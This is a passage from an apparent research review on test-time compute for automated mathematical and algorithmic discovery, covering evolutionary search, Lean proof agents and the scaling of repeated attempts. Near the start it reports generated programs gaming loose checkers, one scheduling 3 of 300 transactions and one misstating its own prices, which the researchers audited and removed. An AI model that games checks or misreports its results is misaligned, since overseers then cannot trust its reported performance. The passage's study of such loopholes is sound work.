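1,000,000 / (1 + time to finish the schedule).

A valid schedule from EvoX finished in 227 time units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program produced a schedule that finished in 46 and scored 21,277, but it included only one transaction from each of three sets of 100 and ignored the other 297. The checker rejected schedules that repeated a transaction but didn't check for missing ones. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted only those that placed all 300 transactions, the ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

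Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with this trick. A group that ran the system three times, as many do, would have had about a 15% chance of seeing the trick, and would then probably have reported a fivefold improvement.

Plain sampling can find such loopholes too, since it also keeps the highest-scoring program. But evolution then builds on them, and every later round that starts from a program using one is wasted. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the trick, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

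Two other checkers had similar gaps. A Cloudcast program misstated its own transfer prices, and removing it cut EvoX's ratio on that task from 1.08 to 1.05. On PRISM, the team filtered out programs that served only 2% of requests. The checkers for circle packing and Heilbronn test the answer itself, and the audit found no cheating on either. Loose checking can therefore make the wrong search method appear to win, which supports the view that checker quality matters at least as much as the method.

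### How much machinery is useful

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method between plain sampling and a full evolutionary system. The method asks the model for 512 edited versions of the best program so far, runs them all, keeps the best one if it is at least as good as that program, and repeats. It has no archive, no separate populations and no rule for keeping variety.

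The plain-sampling baseline always asked the model to edit the original program. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. The best run used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, and scored 2.635983 after 14 rounds, or about 7,200 programs. On Erdős's overlap problem, Hill Sampling again produced the best single result, although plain sampling had a high average. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly.

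The team then tested the usual components of evolutionary search on the overlap problem, including archives of top programs, prompts with several earlier programs, separate populations and the output from running the code. None of these additions gave a significant advantage, and most made results worse.

Beck and colleagues matched the methods by the number of model replies, so the objection about proposals and tokens applies here too. It probably matters less, because both methods put one existing program in the prompt. A bigger limitation is that they ran each method three times and used a different model for each problem, so it is hard to tell whether the problem or the model caused a difference.

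In their study, removing the starting hints and code made no difference on circles but hurt results on the overlap problem. On sets, the starting code misled the search by looking only at whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets can contain numbers in the millions. The team later removed that code, told a different model that good sets are large and sparse, and gave programs more time to run. The result rose from about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score to 99%.

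*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* has the most thorough statistics on the same question. The researchers took apart OpenEvolve and the search part of another system, TTT-Discover, and rebuilt them one component at a time. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using 3.1 million model replies. The baseline was a simple greedy search, much like Hill Sampling, that always edits the best program so far.

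No harness reliably beat greedy search, and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last. The strongest harness edited a random earlier program 20% of the time. It initially looked better than greedy search (p = 0.023), but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the many harnesses tested (p = 0.68).

They then tried choosing a harness during the run by starting 12 different ones, dropping the weaker ones after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of a full run, and finishing only one. This used the same budget as five full runs of greedy search and raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem.

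The study didn't test plain sampling, so it can't show whether keeping the best program beats starting from scratch each time. It found that most of the complexity in evolutionary systems adds little over the simplest method of keeping the best program.

### A genetic algorithm on quantum codes

Evolutionary search doesn't need a language model. A genetic algorithm changes and recombines candidates by fixed random rules, so comparing it with a model-guided search gives a rough idea of what the model contributes.

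Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, made this comparison while looking for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code stores k protected qubits, the units of quantum information, in n physical ones. Its distance d is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the stored information without being noticed. A common figure of merit is

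k · d² / n.

A well-known code with n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12 scores 12.

The first measure was how many protected qubits each method could store, summed over eight grid sizes. A genetic algorithm that edited the same kind of program as the model scored 1,037 on average using 14,000 evaluations, while the best model-guided search scored 704 using 213,000.

But all of the genetic algorithm's codes had a distance of 2 or less. A distance-2 code can detect a single error but not correct it, and its figure of merit is at most 2 because k can't exceed n/2. A simpler genetic algorithm found some codes with distances of 4 to 6, but their figures of merit were at most 4. The model-guided search found a code with a figure of merit of 12, but it was two copies of the 144-qubit code side by side. The best indivisible code it found scored 8.

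The researchers warn against reading much into this. The budgets were unequal, and the genetic algorithm was excellent at maximising its score, but that score left out distance, which a code needs to be useful. The model-guided search did get distance estimates, but some were up to 12 times too high. The model's most successful early idea was a new strategy that separated the code's two variables, which random edits could not have invented. Exact calculations later showed that every code from that family had a distance of only 2 or 4.

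### Which tasks reward improvement in steps

A simple model helps to explain why the results differ so much between tasks. Suppose a good answer needs s separate improvements, and each one appears in a fresh program with probability q. Plain sampling must get all of them in one program, which takes about 1/qˢ attempts. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about s/q proposals, each costing as much as six samples. With q = 1/10, the costs in samples are:

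| Improvements needed | Plain sampling | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 240 |

Step-by-step search beats plain sampling when the answer needs several improvements that the model seldom makes together, as long as each one raises the score. If the model can produce nearly the whole answer in one attempt, plain sampling works better.

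The Heilbronn problem fits this description. Eleven points form 165 triangles, and moving one point to enlarge the smallest triangle can shrink others, so there is a long series of small gains to make. Oved and colleagues also attribute the large margin on this problem to a long path on which editing a good program keeps improving it. Results from the other studies are consistent with this. In the $20 comparison, the batches reached 0.0365 and plain sampling reached 0.0334. In the harness study, tree search produced its largest gains on this problem.

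By contrast, all three $20 methods got the same answer on the uncertainty inequality and the 16-point distance problem, presumably because one call to a numerical optimiser is enough. Working in steps also helps little on sums and differences of sets, where plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve and Hill Sampling found its best set in the second round.

Circle packing falls in between, and which side it falls on may depend on the model. A stronger model fits more of the improvements into a single program, which raises q and reduces the number of steps needed. Plain sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2% of the record, while plain sampling from GPT-5 mini scored a few percent below evolutionary runs with the same model. The budgets differed, and no study has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, evolutionary search will add less on today's problems as models improve, and its advantage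 will move to harder problems that need more steps.

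## Does specialised proof search beat a general model in a simple loop?

Elaborate search added little on problems where every candidate gets a score. Specialised systems seem more likely to help with proofs. Lean doesn't score an unfinished proof, but it can check each step separately, which a search procedure can use. Several groups have built such systems, including provers trained only on Lean and models that rate unfinished arguments.

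### How AlphaProof searches

A Lean proof is a series of tactics, commands that each carry out one step of the argument. Lean tracks the proof state, which consists of the goals still to prove and the facts available for proving them. Suppose the goal is to prove that n + 0 = n for every whole number n. The tactic "induction" replaces it with two goals, to prove that 0 + 0 = 0 and to prove that if n + 0 = n, then (n + 1) + 0 = n + 1. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

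AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system in the 2024 Olympiad test, treats proof search as a game in which each proof state is a position and each tactic is a move. The possible moves form a tree. With ten plausible tactics at every state, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step sequences, far too many to try. AlphaProof therefore uses a neural network to suggest tactics and estimate which states are promising, and it searches mostly from those. Lean rejects invalid moves immediately. AlphaProof can also try to prove that a goal is false.

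Some of AlphaProof's successes came from a slower mode in which it generates variants of a single problem and trains on them before returning to the original.

### A population of unfinished proofs

In Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a general language model plans the proof and AlphaProof fills in the gaps. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean lets "sorry" stand in for a missing argument, so a file can compile with several gaps in it. The team calls such a file a sketch. The full version of the system works like this:

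1. One of ten prover agents, all running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, draws a sketch from a shared population, along with two others for inspiration.
2. The agent makes up to 90 edits. Lean compiles the file after each one and returns any errors.
3. Up to five times per session, the agent sends the open goals to AlphaProof, which usually gets 400 passes through the tree for each. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message, and the system stores proofs and disproofs so that every agent can reuse them.
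4. If the edited sketch compiles and still states the original theorem, it joins the population.
5. Meanwhile, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time on their clarity, plausibility and novelty. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players.

The ratings stand in for the score that Lean doesn't provide. In step 1, the system considers the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and picks the one with the largest value of

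q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, v is how often the system has already drawn that sketch, and V is the total number of draws across all 64. After 400 draws, a sketch that no agent has tried gets a bonus of 4, while one with 39 draws gets 0.1. An untried sketch therefore goes ahead of even the top-rated one, and ratings matter more once every sketch has had a turn.

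Erdős problem 125 shows how the agent and AlphaProof divide the work. It concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The agent proved that they don't. In the session the paper illustrates, AlphaProof proved all but one of the open goals in ten minutes. Gemini split the remaining goal, which it assessed as too big, into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved those in under three minutes.

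### Nine Erdős problems and a basic agent

The team ran the full system on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems in a public collection as of early February 2026. It solved nine, about 2.5%, including two questions from 1970. The model cost a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 failed searches. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

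The failures show a weakness in rating unfinished proofs. In a sample of unsolved problems, the highest-rated sketches often moved the whole difficulty into one gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Instructions against this did not stop it. Other sketches relied on supposedly published results that did not exist.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested how much of the full system the nine successes had needed. Their basic agent has no shared population, no ratings and no AlphaProof. Each copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro works alone on its own file and reads Lean's errors. At the end of a session it leaves notes in the file, and it starts the next session from that file.

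The basic agent solved all nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder ones, problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others. The comparison favoured the full system because it used only problems that system had already solved. The basic agent could at best tie on the number solved, and it might have done better on the 344 problems left out.

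AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 hours per problem on Google's AI chips (roughly $140 at the paper's quoted rate). The basic loop also solved none when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models and ran 100 attempts per problem. Giving one of the smaller models access to AlphaProof did not help. The strong general model was therefore the only part the system could not do without.

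When planning the large run, the team chose the full system because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They credit the basic agent's success to better language models and Lean's feedback and expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink.

### The same 492 conjectures with three tools

For *OEIS Open*, published in August 2026, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gave the 492 sequence conjectures to general models in a much simpler setup. The agent had a text editor, a command line that could run Lean, Python and algebra software, and a tool that reported its remaining time and tokens. It worked until it had proved or disproved the conjecture or had spent $50.

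Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures, or 30%. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, against 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. The general models' successes cost between $6 and $10 each on average, close to the $10 that DeepMind's team estimated for AlphaProof Nexus. The total budgets may still have differed, because these averages leave out spending on the conjectures that each system failed to settle.

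Some of the results are disproofs, including one of a 2013 conjecture by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun. It concerns how many of the numbers 2ᵏ − k, starting from k = 1, it takes to get every possible remainder on division by n. Sun conjectured that the answer is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. A model found that this fails at n = 550,172, where it takes at least 17,135,927 numbers and the conjectured limit is at most 17,135,926. The model then proved the conjecture false in Lean, in a run that cost $56 under a higher spending cap.

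Adamczewski also tried two additions on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with the cap raised to $200. One was an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The other was a richer agent loop that could delegate work to subagents, keep a lasting memory and maintain a to-do list. Neither changed the solve rate. The library result may not apply to better-studied problems. Nearly half the 492 conjectures concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no references, so there may have been little to look up.

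More spending did help. Adamczewski plotted the share of conjectures each model had settled against its spending per conjecture, and the share rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. Going from $5 to $50 would therefore help about as much as going from $50 to $500. The curves had not levelled off at $200, where Claude Fable 5 reached 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. They are only a rough guide to results on a smaller budget, because the agents knew their spending limits and might have worked differently under a lower one.

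The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus is seriously confounded because both the harness and the model changed. Nexus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out about two and three months later. Jiang and colleagues warn that comparisons across model generations also need to account for differences in tools, training data and inference budget.

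Budget alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Nexus. On the spending curve, each tenfold increase adds ten points, so a gap that size would take more than a hundredfold difference in spending. It is harder to judge how much the newer models contributed. On the 100-conjecture subset, the newest models led the previous generation by only a few points, but in DeepMind's test, switching to a smaller model cut the number of problems the basic agent solved from nine to zero.

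The two studies also counted results differently. DeepMind's 44 proofs had passed a manual check that each Lean statement matched its conjecture. Adamczewski used the statements as they were, and thinks some are probably mistranslated and easier to settle than the originals.

### Holding the model fixed

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, October 2026) removed much of this confound by comparing harnesses that run on the same model and adding up what each one spent on tokens. The paper's own harness, also called h1, gives a model a Lean file to edit. Lean checks every edit and returns the errors and remaining goals, and the model can search Lean's library or test a fragment of proof separately. After a set number of turns, or when the model submits the file, a strict checker tests whether the file proves the original statement. If it doesn't, a second call to a language model condenses the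 session into notes, and the model continues from the same file. The harness gives the model no guidance on how to split up the theorem or which idea to try next.

One comparison of h1 and Goedel-Architect used PutnamBench, 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, translated into Lean. Goedel-Architect first plans the lemmas it needs and how they depend on each other, then assigns separate agents to prove them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, h1 solved 598 problems in one attempt each, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, starting from informal proofs, solved 597 in the best of four runs, at $1.47 per problem.

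h1 and Goedel-Architect tied on problems solved, but the price difference is less certain than it looks. Moalla and colleagues ran DeepSeek on their own machines, so they had to estimate what the same work would cost through a paid service, and they don't know which token prices Goedel-Architect used. Their cost table also lists the related V4 Pro model for the 597 result, so the models may not match exactly. In single attempts at a smaller budget, solving about 508 problems cost almost the same with each system, $0.46 for h1 and $0.44 for Goedel-Architect.

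Goedel-Architect also tested a simple baseline, which solved only 54.5% of a 200-problem subset with up to 32 tries. Using the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full set in one try, which shows how a weak baseline can make a complicated system look necessary.

PutnamBench problems and a set of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled test proving rather than discovery, because their answers are known. AlphaProof had solved 50 of the conjectures. DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 matched that number with a cap estimated at less than $0.30 per problem, although it may have seen some of the published arguments in training.

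The Erdős problems that Nexus had solved are closer to discovery. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the same Gemini 3.1 Pro on the six whose results the DeepMind paper plots in its main text, making 16 attempts at each. The table covers the five that all three systems solved at least once. As in the DeepMind paper, costs are averaged over successful searches only and include the failed attempts that ran in parallel with a successful one.

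| System | Attempts | Solve rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus, basic agent | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus, full system | 1 | 76% | $317, without AlphaProof's cost |
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |

The sixth problem is number 125, where all 16 h1 attempts failed because Lean timed out and could not recover. The full Nexus system solves it about half the time, so leaving it out makes h1 look better by comparison. Across all six problems, a single attempt succeeds 68.75% of the time for h1, 71.67% for full Nexus and 35.67% for the basic agent. So h1 roughly matches the full system on success, at a lower cost on the problems it can handle.

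The researchers also ran h1 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 statements that the public collection marked as open, and it settled eight. For one of these, h1 proved that the van der Waerden number W(k) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of 2ᵏ. W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue gives some k evenly spaced numbers the same colour. The 3.4% success rate isn't comparable with Nexus's nine of 353, because both the list and the model were different.

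The run also uncovered mistranslated statements. For example, h1 disproved a Lean version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, an open problem about the shapes of spaces. The translation omitted a condition, so it covered spaces that the real conjecture excludes.

Hand-built decomposition did better in a few cases. MerLean, which repeatedly breaks a theorem into lemmas, proved ten of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, while h1 proved nine, with both using Claude Opus 4.7. MerLean took just over three hours to prove a theorem about groups of symmetries that h1 failed to prove in eleven attempts costing $6,000 in total. h1 did prove that theorem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol instead. MerLean might also improve with a newer model, but nobody has run that comparison.

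### One long attempt or several short ones

DeepMind's basic agent had matched the full system only by making many attempts at each problem. Moalla and colleagues asked whether a single attempt with more money to spend could also match it, since a model that keeps working can drop a failed approach and try another.

On the five Erdős problems, one h1 attempt per problem reached a solve rate of 82.5% at an average cost of $138, including spending on failures. Groups of three attempts needed $202 to reach at least that rate, but at larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher solve rates than a single attempt.

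The researchers use an invented example to show when repeated attempts help. Suppose an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof after $1 and a 10% chance of finding one after $100, and otherwise fails after $100. One attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two attempts in parallel, both stopped as soon as either succeeds, succeed 99% of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because a quick proof in one usually cuts short an expensive search in the other. If an attempt is instead making steady progress towards a long proof, starting again loses that progress. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of problem they have, and Moalla and colleagues suggest letting the model choose instead of fixing the choice by hand.

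### A good connection to Lean

Simple loops can perform very differently. AxProverBase, another minimal agent, rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 edits the existing file. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69.

Much of the difference between AxProverBase and h1 comes from wasted checks. About 42% of AxProverBase's failed checks stopped at a line that tried to load a nonexistent library file. h1 avoids this error by loading the whole library in advance. On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase spent $20.01 on 287 checks without finding a proof, while h1 found one for $0.15 with 20 small edits.

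Token prices also favour small edits. Rereading earlier text in the same conversation is heavily discounted, and newly written text can cost a hundred times as much. New text made up 89% of AxProverBase's bill and 34% of h1's.

Models get worse as a conversation grows longer. h1 solved 72 of the 100 Putnam problems when it condensed its notes every ten turns, compared with 50 when it did so after every turn and 60 when it waited 200 turns.

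The harness also has to keep the model working on the proof. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems. It solved 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and Opus 4.8 solved 83 in h1. On one problem, Claude Code with those tools submitted an unchanged file 170 times. On the same problem, h1 revised its file after each of 17 rejections and found a proof.

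On the six open Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions beat six attempts with a one-line instruction. The detailed instructions explain the tools and the rules for a valid proof, and tell the model not to give up because a problem is open. So the claim that a "simple loop" matches a specialised system holds only for a carefully engineered loop. In h1, that engineering went into the connection to Lean, and the model chose the mathematical strategy.

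### The simple loop is still a search

One of h1's accepted proofs, for a 1992 Putnam problem, took 1,123 rounds, and another took 95 hours of active work. In each round the model proposes changes, Lean rejects what fails, and the rest carries over to the next round in the file and notes. This is a generate-and-filter search in which each version builds on the last, like the greedy search on scored problems.

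These results therefore count against hand-built search procedures, but not against spending compute. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 588 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average of $5.28 per problem, and 670 at $9.17. Both *OEIS Open* and Moalla and colleagues cite Sutton's essay in support of simple loops. Their data best fit the part of his argument about compute, because the plain methods kept improving as the budget grew.

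The evidence on model quality supports the reasoning view. Small models in the basic Nexus loop solved nothing in 100 attempts per problem, and a newer model in an otherwise unchanged h1 closed a gap that eleven further attempts had left open. But Lean checked every step in all of these systems, so the studies can't show how a simple loop would do without a checker. Outsiders also don't know how much practice with Lean the general models had in training.

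Parallel systems may still be faster. Numina, which lets a coding agent consult other models, solved the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in 3,889 minutes of total working time. With GPT-5.2 alone, h1 needed 9,636 minutes, though its run cost $565 and Numina had a budget of up to $1,800. h1 works on one file at a time, so it can't yet handle projects the size of the Navier–Stokes effort. Moalla and colleagues propose adding parallel agents that communicate freely instead of following a fixed hierarchy, but they have not tested this.

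## What more compute buys: more attempts, longer attempts or a better model

Simple loops around a general model kept solving more problems as their budgets grew. Extra compute can be used for more attempts at a problem, a longer attempt, or training a better model. How much each helps depends mostly on a single attempt's chance of success and how much that chance varies between problems.

### The chance that one of N attempts succeeds

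Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts don't affect each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success and 299 give a 95% chance. Returns diminish, so the first 69 attempts add 50 percentage points and the next 69 add 25. When p is small, an even chance takes about 0.7/p attempts and a 95% chance takes about 3/p.

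The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of competition problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when the researchers had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the largest gain in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that with enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so further attempts don't help if that answer is wrong.

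### Problem sets with a hard tail

Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems. If a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems and a 0.01% chance on the other half, the average is about 5%, but repeated attempts would give very different results than if every problem had a 5% chance.

| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem has p = 5% | Solved if half have 10% and half 0.01% |
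|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 82% |

After 100 attempts, the model has solved nearly all of the easier half of the problems and about 1% of the harder half. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 raises the overall solve rate by only four percentage points. The model needs about 6,900 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving any one of the harder problems.

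Brown and colleagues saw the same flattening in practice. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. On several other tasks, the share solved rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold.

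Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained such smooth curves in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single problem, the chance of still having no solution falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N, which they confirmed on 128 competition problems. Averaged over a whole set of problems, though, this chance can fall much more slowly, as a power law (in proportion to a fixed power of N).

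A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose the problems' success chances are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all those chances, which is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1).

So 10% of the problems remain after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. After N attempts, the remaining problems are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so how fast the unsolved share falls depends on how many problems have p very close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large N, the unsolved share falls like N⁻ᵇ if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. In the example, b is 1. If b were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the unsolved share.

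They also explained why one model was an exception in an experiment on getting models to produce harmful answers. With repeated attempts, the average failure rate against that model fell faster than any power law, because there were no prompts with a near-zero chance of success to slow the decline.

A heavy tail is bad news for brute force, because each round of attempts leaves a harder set of problems behind. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters α and β, the average chance among problems still unsolved after n rounds is

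α / (α + β + n).

If the chances of success are spread evenly, α and β are both 1, so the average chance starts at 50% and drops to 1% among problems still unsolved after 98 rounds. Someone with a long list of open problems may therefore solve more by trying each once than by trying a few repeatedly. OpenAI's October sweep through about 4,000 problems fits this reasoning.

Open problems probably have a heavier tail of hard cases than benchmark problems, since people have already solved the easy ones. Some may have no solution that a checker could accept, so p is exactly zero. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) found a hard tail on discovery tasks drawn from scientific papers. Brute-force sampling levelled off, and the chance of success stayed near zero for many papers. Each attempt has to find a suitable inspiration and then build a hypothesis on it, so the chance of success is tiny if either step is unlikely.

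### Guessing the curve from a few attempts

Forecasters want to run a few attempts per problem and predict what thousands would achieve. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the usual method, fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, predicts badly. A power law often appears only after many attempts, so a line fitted to the first few can follow a trend that later disappears. They instead fitted a beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem. Their forecasts were much closer than the older ones to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem.

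Their method still has to assume a shape for the unobserved part of the tail. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), n attempts per problem only partly determine the success rate at more than n attempts, however many problems the test includes. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, n attempts can reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across problems, but the success rate with more attempts also depends on the averages of higher powers. The paper recommends publishing a forecast alongside the full range of curves that fit the data.

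### Longer attempts

The formula for N attempts assumes that each one starts from nothing. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier tries, such as repairing code after an error message. In a long attempt, the model can use a half-finished proof, a proved lemma or a note about a dead end from earlier steps, so its chance of success can rise as the work goes on.

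Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, split a proof into two stages: discovering a workable strategy and executing it. They measured work in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. If a model discovers a strategy with probability α in each block, and completes the proof within ℓ blocks of the discovery with probability ε(ℓ), its chance of success within K blocks is

s(K) = Σₖ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1),

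where k runs from 1 to K and is the block in which the discovery happens.

Suppose α is 5% and the budget is eight blocks. The best way to divide the budget depends on how long the execution takes.

| Eight blocks divided into | Execution finishes in the block of discovery | Execution needs one more block |
|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts of 1 block | 34% | 0% |
| 4 attempts of 2 blocks | 34% | 19% |
| 2 attempts of 4 blocks | 34% | 26% |
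| 1 attempt of 8 blocks | 34% | 30% |

If a model can carry out a strategy quickly once it finds one, only the total budget matters. If this takes time, short attempts keep ending before the model can carry out a good idea. Restarting works better when a model that has found a strategy either completes it at once or never does. If the model completes it only half the time, eight short attempts succeed 18% of the time and one long attempt 17%.

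To measure execution separately, Hasan and colleagues gave models a correct strategy of at most 25 words and had them write the proof. Each model made three attempts at each of 57 olympiad-level problems with known solutions, for 171 runs. GPT-5.5 completed 162 runs within one block and 168 within eight, so extra time helped it little once it had the strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight. Results from short attempts alone predicted GPT-5.5's longer runs well. For Opus, adding the execution measurements cut the typical error in predicting a single long attempt from 7.2 solved runs to 2.9.

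The same study estimated whether it was better to continue an unfinished attempt or start again. Restarting was clearly better for a third model, Muse Spark 1.2, while continuing was somewhat better for Opus. One likely reason is that Muse often stopped too soon. In 38 of its 171 unaided runs, it found no gaps in its own work and ended the attempt without ever having produced a correct proof.

A long attempt can therefore carry mistakes forward as well as progress. In an older experiment, reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a model trained to revise its answers turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Checking each version and keeping the one that passed prevents this. That may be part of why long attempts worked well for h1, where Lean checked every edit, and why editing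 the best program so far beat starting over on circle packing.

### How many attempts a better model is worth

A weaker model can sometimes make up for its lower success rate by trying more often. To match one attempt by a model with success chance p, a model with the smaller chance q needs

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

attempts, which is roughly p/q when both are small. If the stronger model succeeds 10% of the time and the weaker one 0.1%, the weaker one needs 105 attempts. It saves money only if its attempts cost less than 1/105 as much.

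Brown and colleagues found that, within a family of models, a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to solve the same share of problems. When they plotted the share solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the models' curves had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. Making more attempts with a weaker model sometimes cost less. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% of bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

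Sometimes no practical number of attempts was enough. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. But on the competition mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000. Ten thousand failures on a problem suggest that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 0.03%, and possibly far lower. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia failed at the programming problems because it had seen too little code in training.

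Current models differ in the same way. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of formalising advanced mathematics in Lean, allowed up to $200 per task. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks, including 66 that every other model missed, and failed only one that another model solved. Yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose tokens are much cheaper, shared the lead with Astra in tasks solved for a given budget. So a cheap model can be better value on the tasks it can do but still fail on dozens that a stronger model solves. Because spending was capped, it is unclear whether a larger budget would have closed some of the gap.

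### Trading training compute for test-time compute

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and test-time compute in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes through self-play and varied how many positions each could search before a move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less test-time compute to play at the same strength, until it was searching only a single position per move.

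Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The same win rate would result if each player drew random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its compute, and the highest number won. This is equivalent to sampling attempts and having a perfect checker pick the best. He thought the agreement might be a coincidence.

In an early comparison of this kind for language models, Snell and colleagues gave a smaller model extra test-time compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. Both used the same total compute for training and answering. By their formula, the smaller model can use about 258 times its normal number of tokens if the developer expects to generate 0.16 tokens for every token of training text, but only about 16 times if the developer expects to generate 22. Heavier use spreads the compute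 saved on training over more answers, so there is less extra compute for each one.

Test-time compute helped more than training on easy and medium questions, but training helped more on the hardest ones, where extra test-time compute added very little. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the smaller model succeeded in 2,048 attempts, so its p was close to zero on the hardest questions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later pushed this trade much further, with a model of 1 billion parameters beating one of 405 billion on a set of competition problems that the small model was capable of solving.

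A theoretical paper, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), suggests why training helps where sampling doesn't. In its simplified model, more training shrinks part of the tail of near-impossible problems, but the rest comes from the difficulty of the problems themselves and remains however much the model learns.

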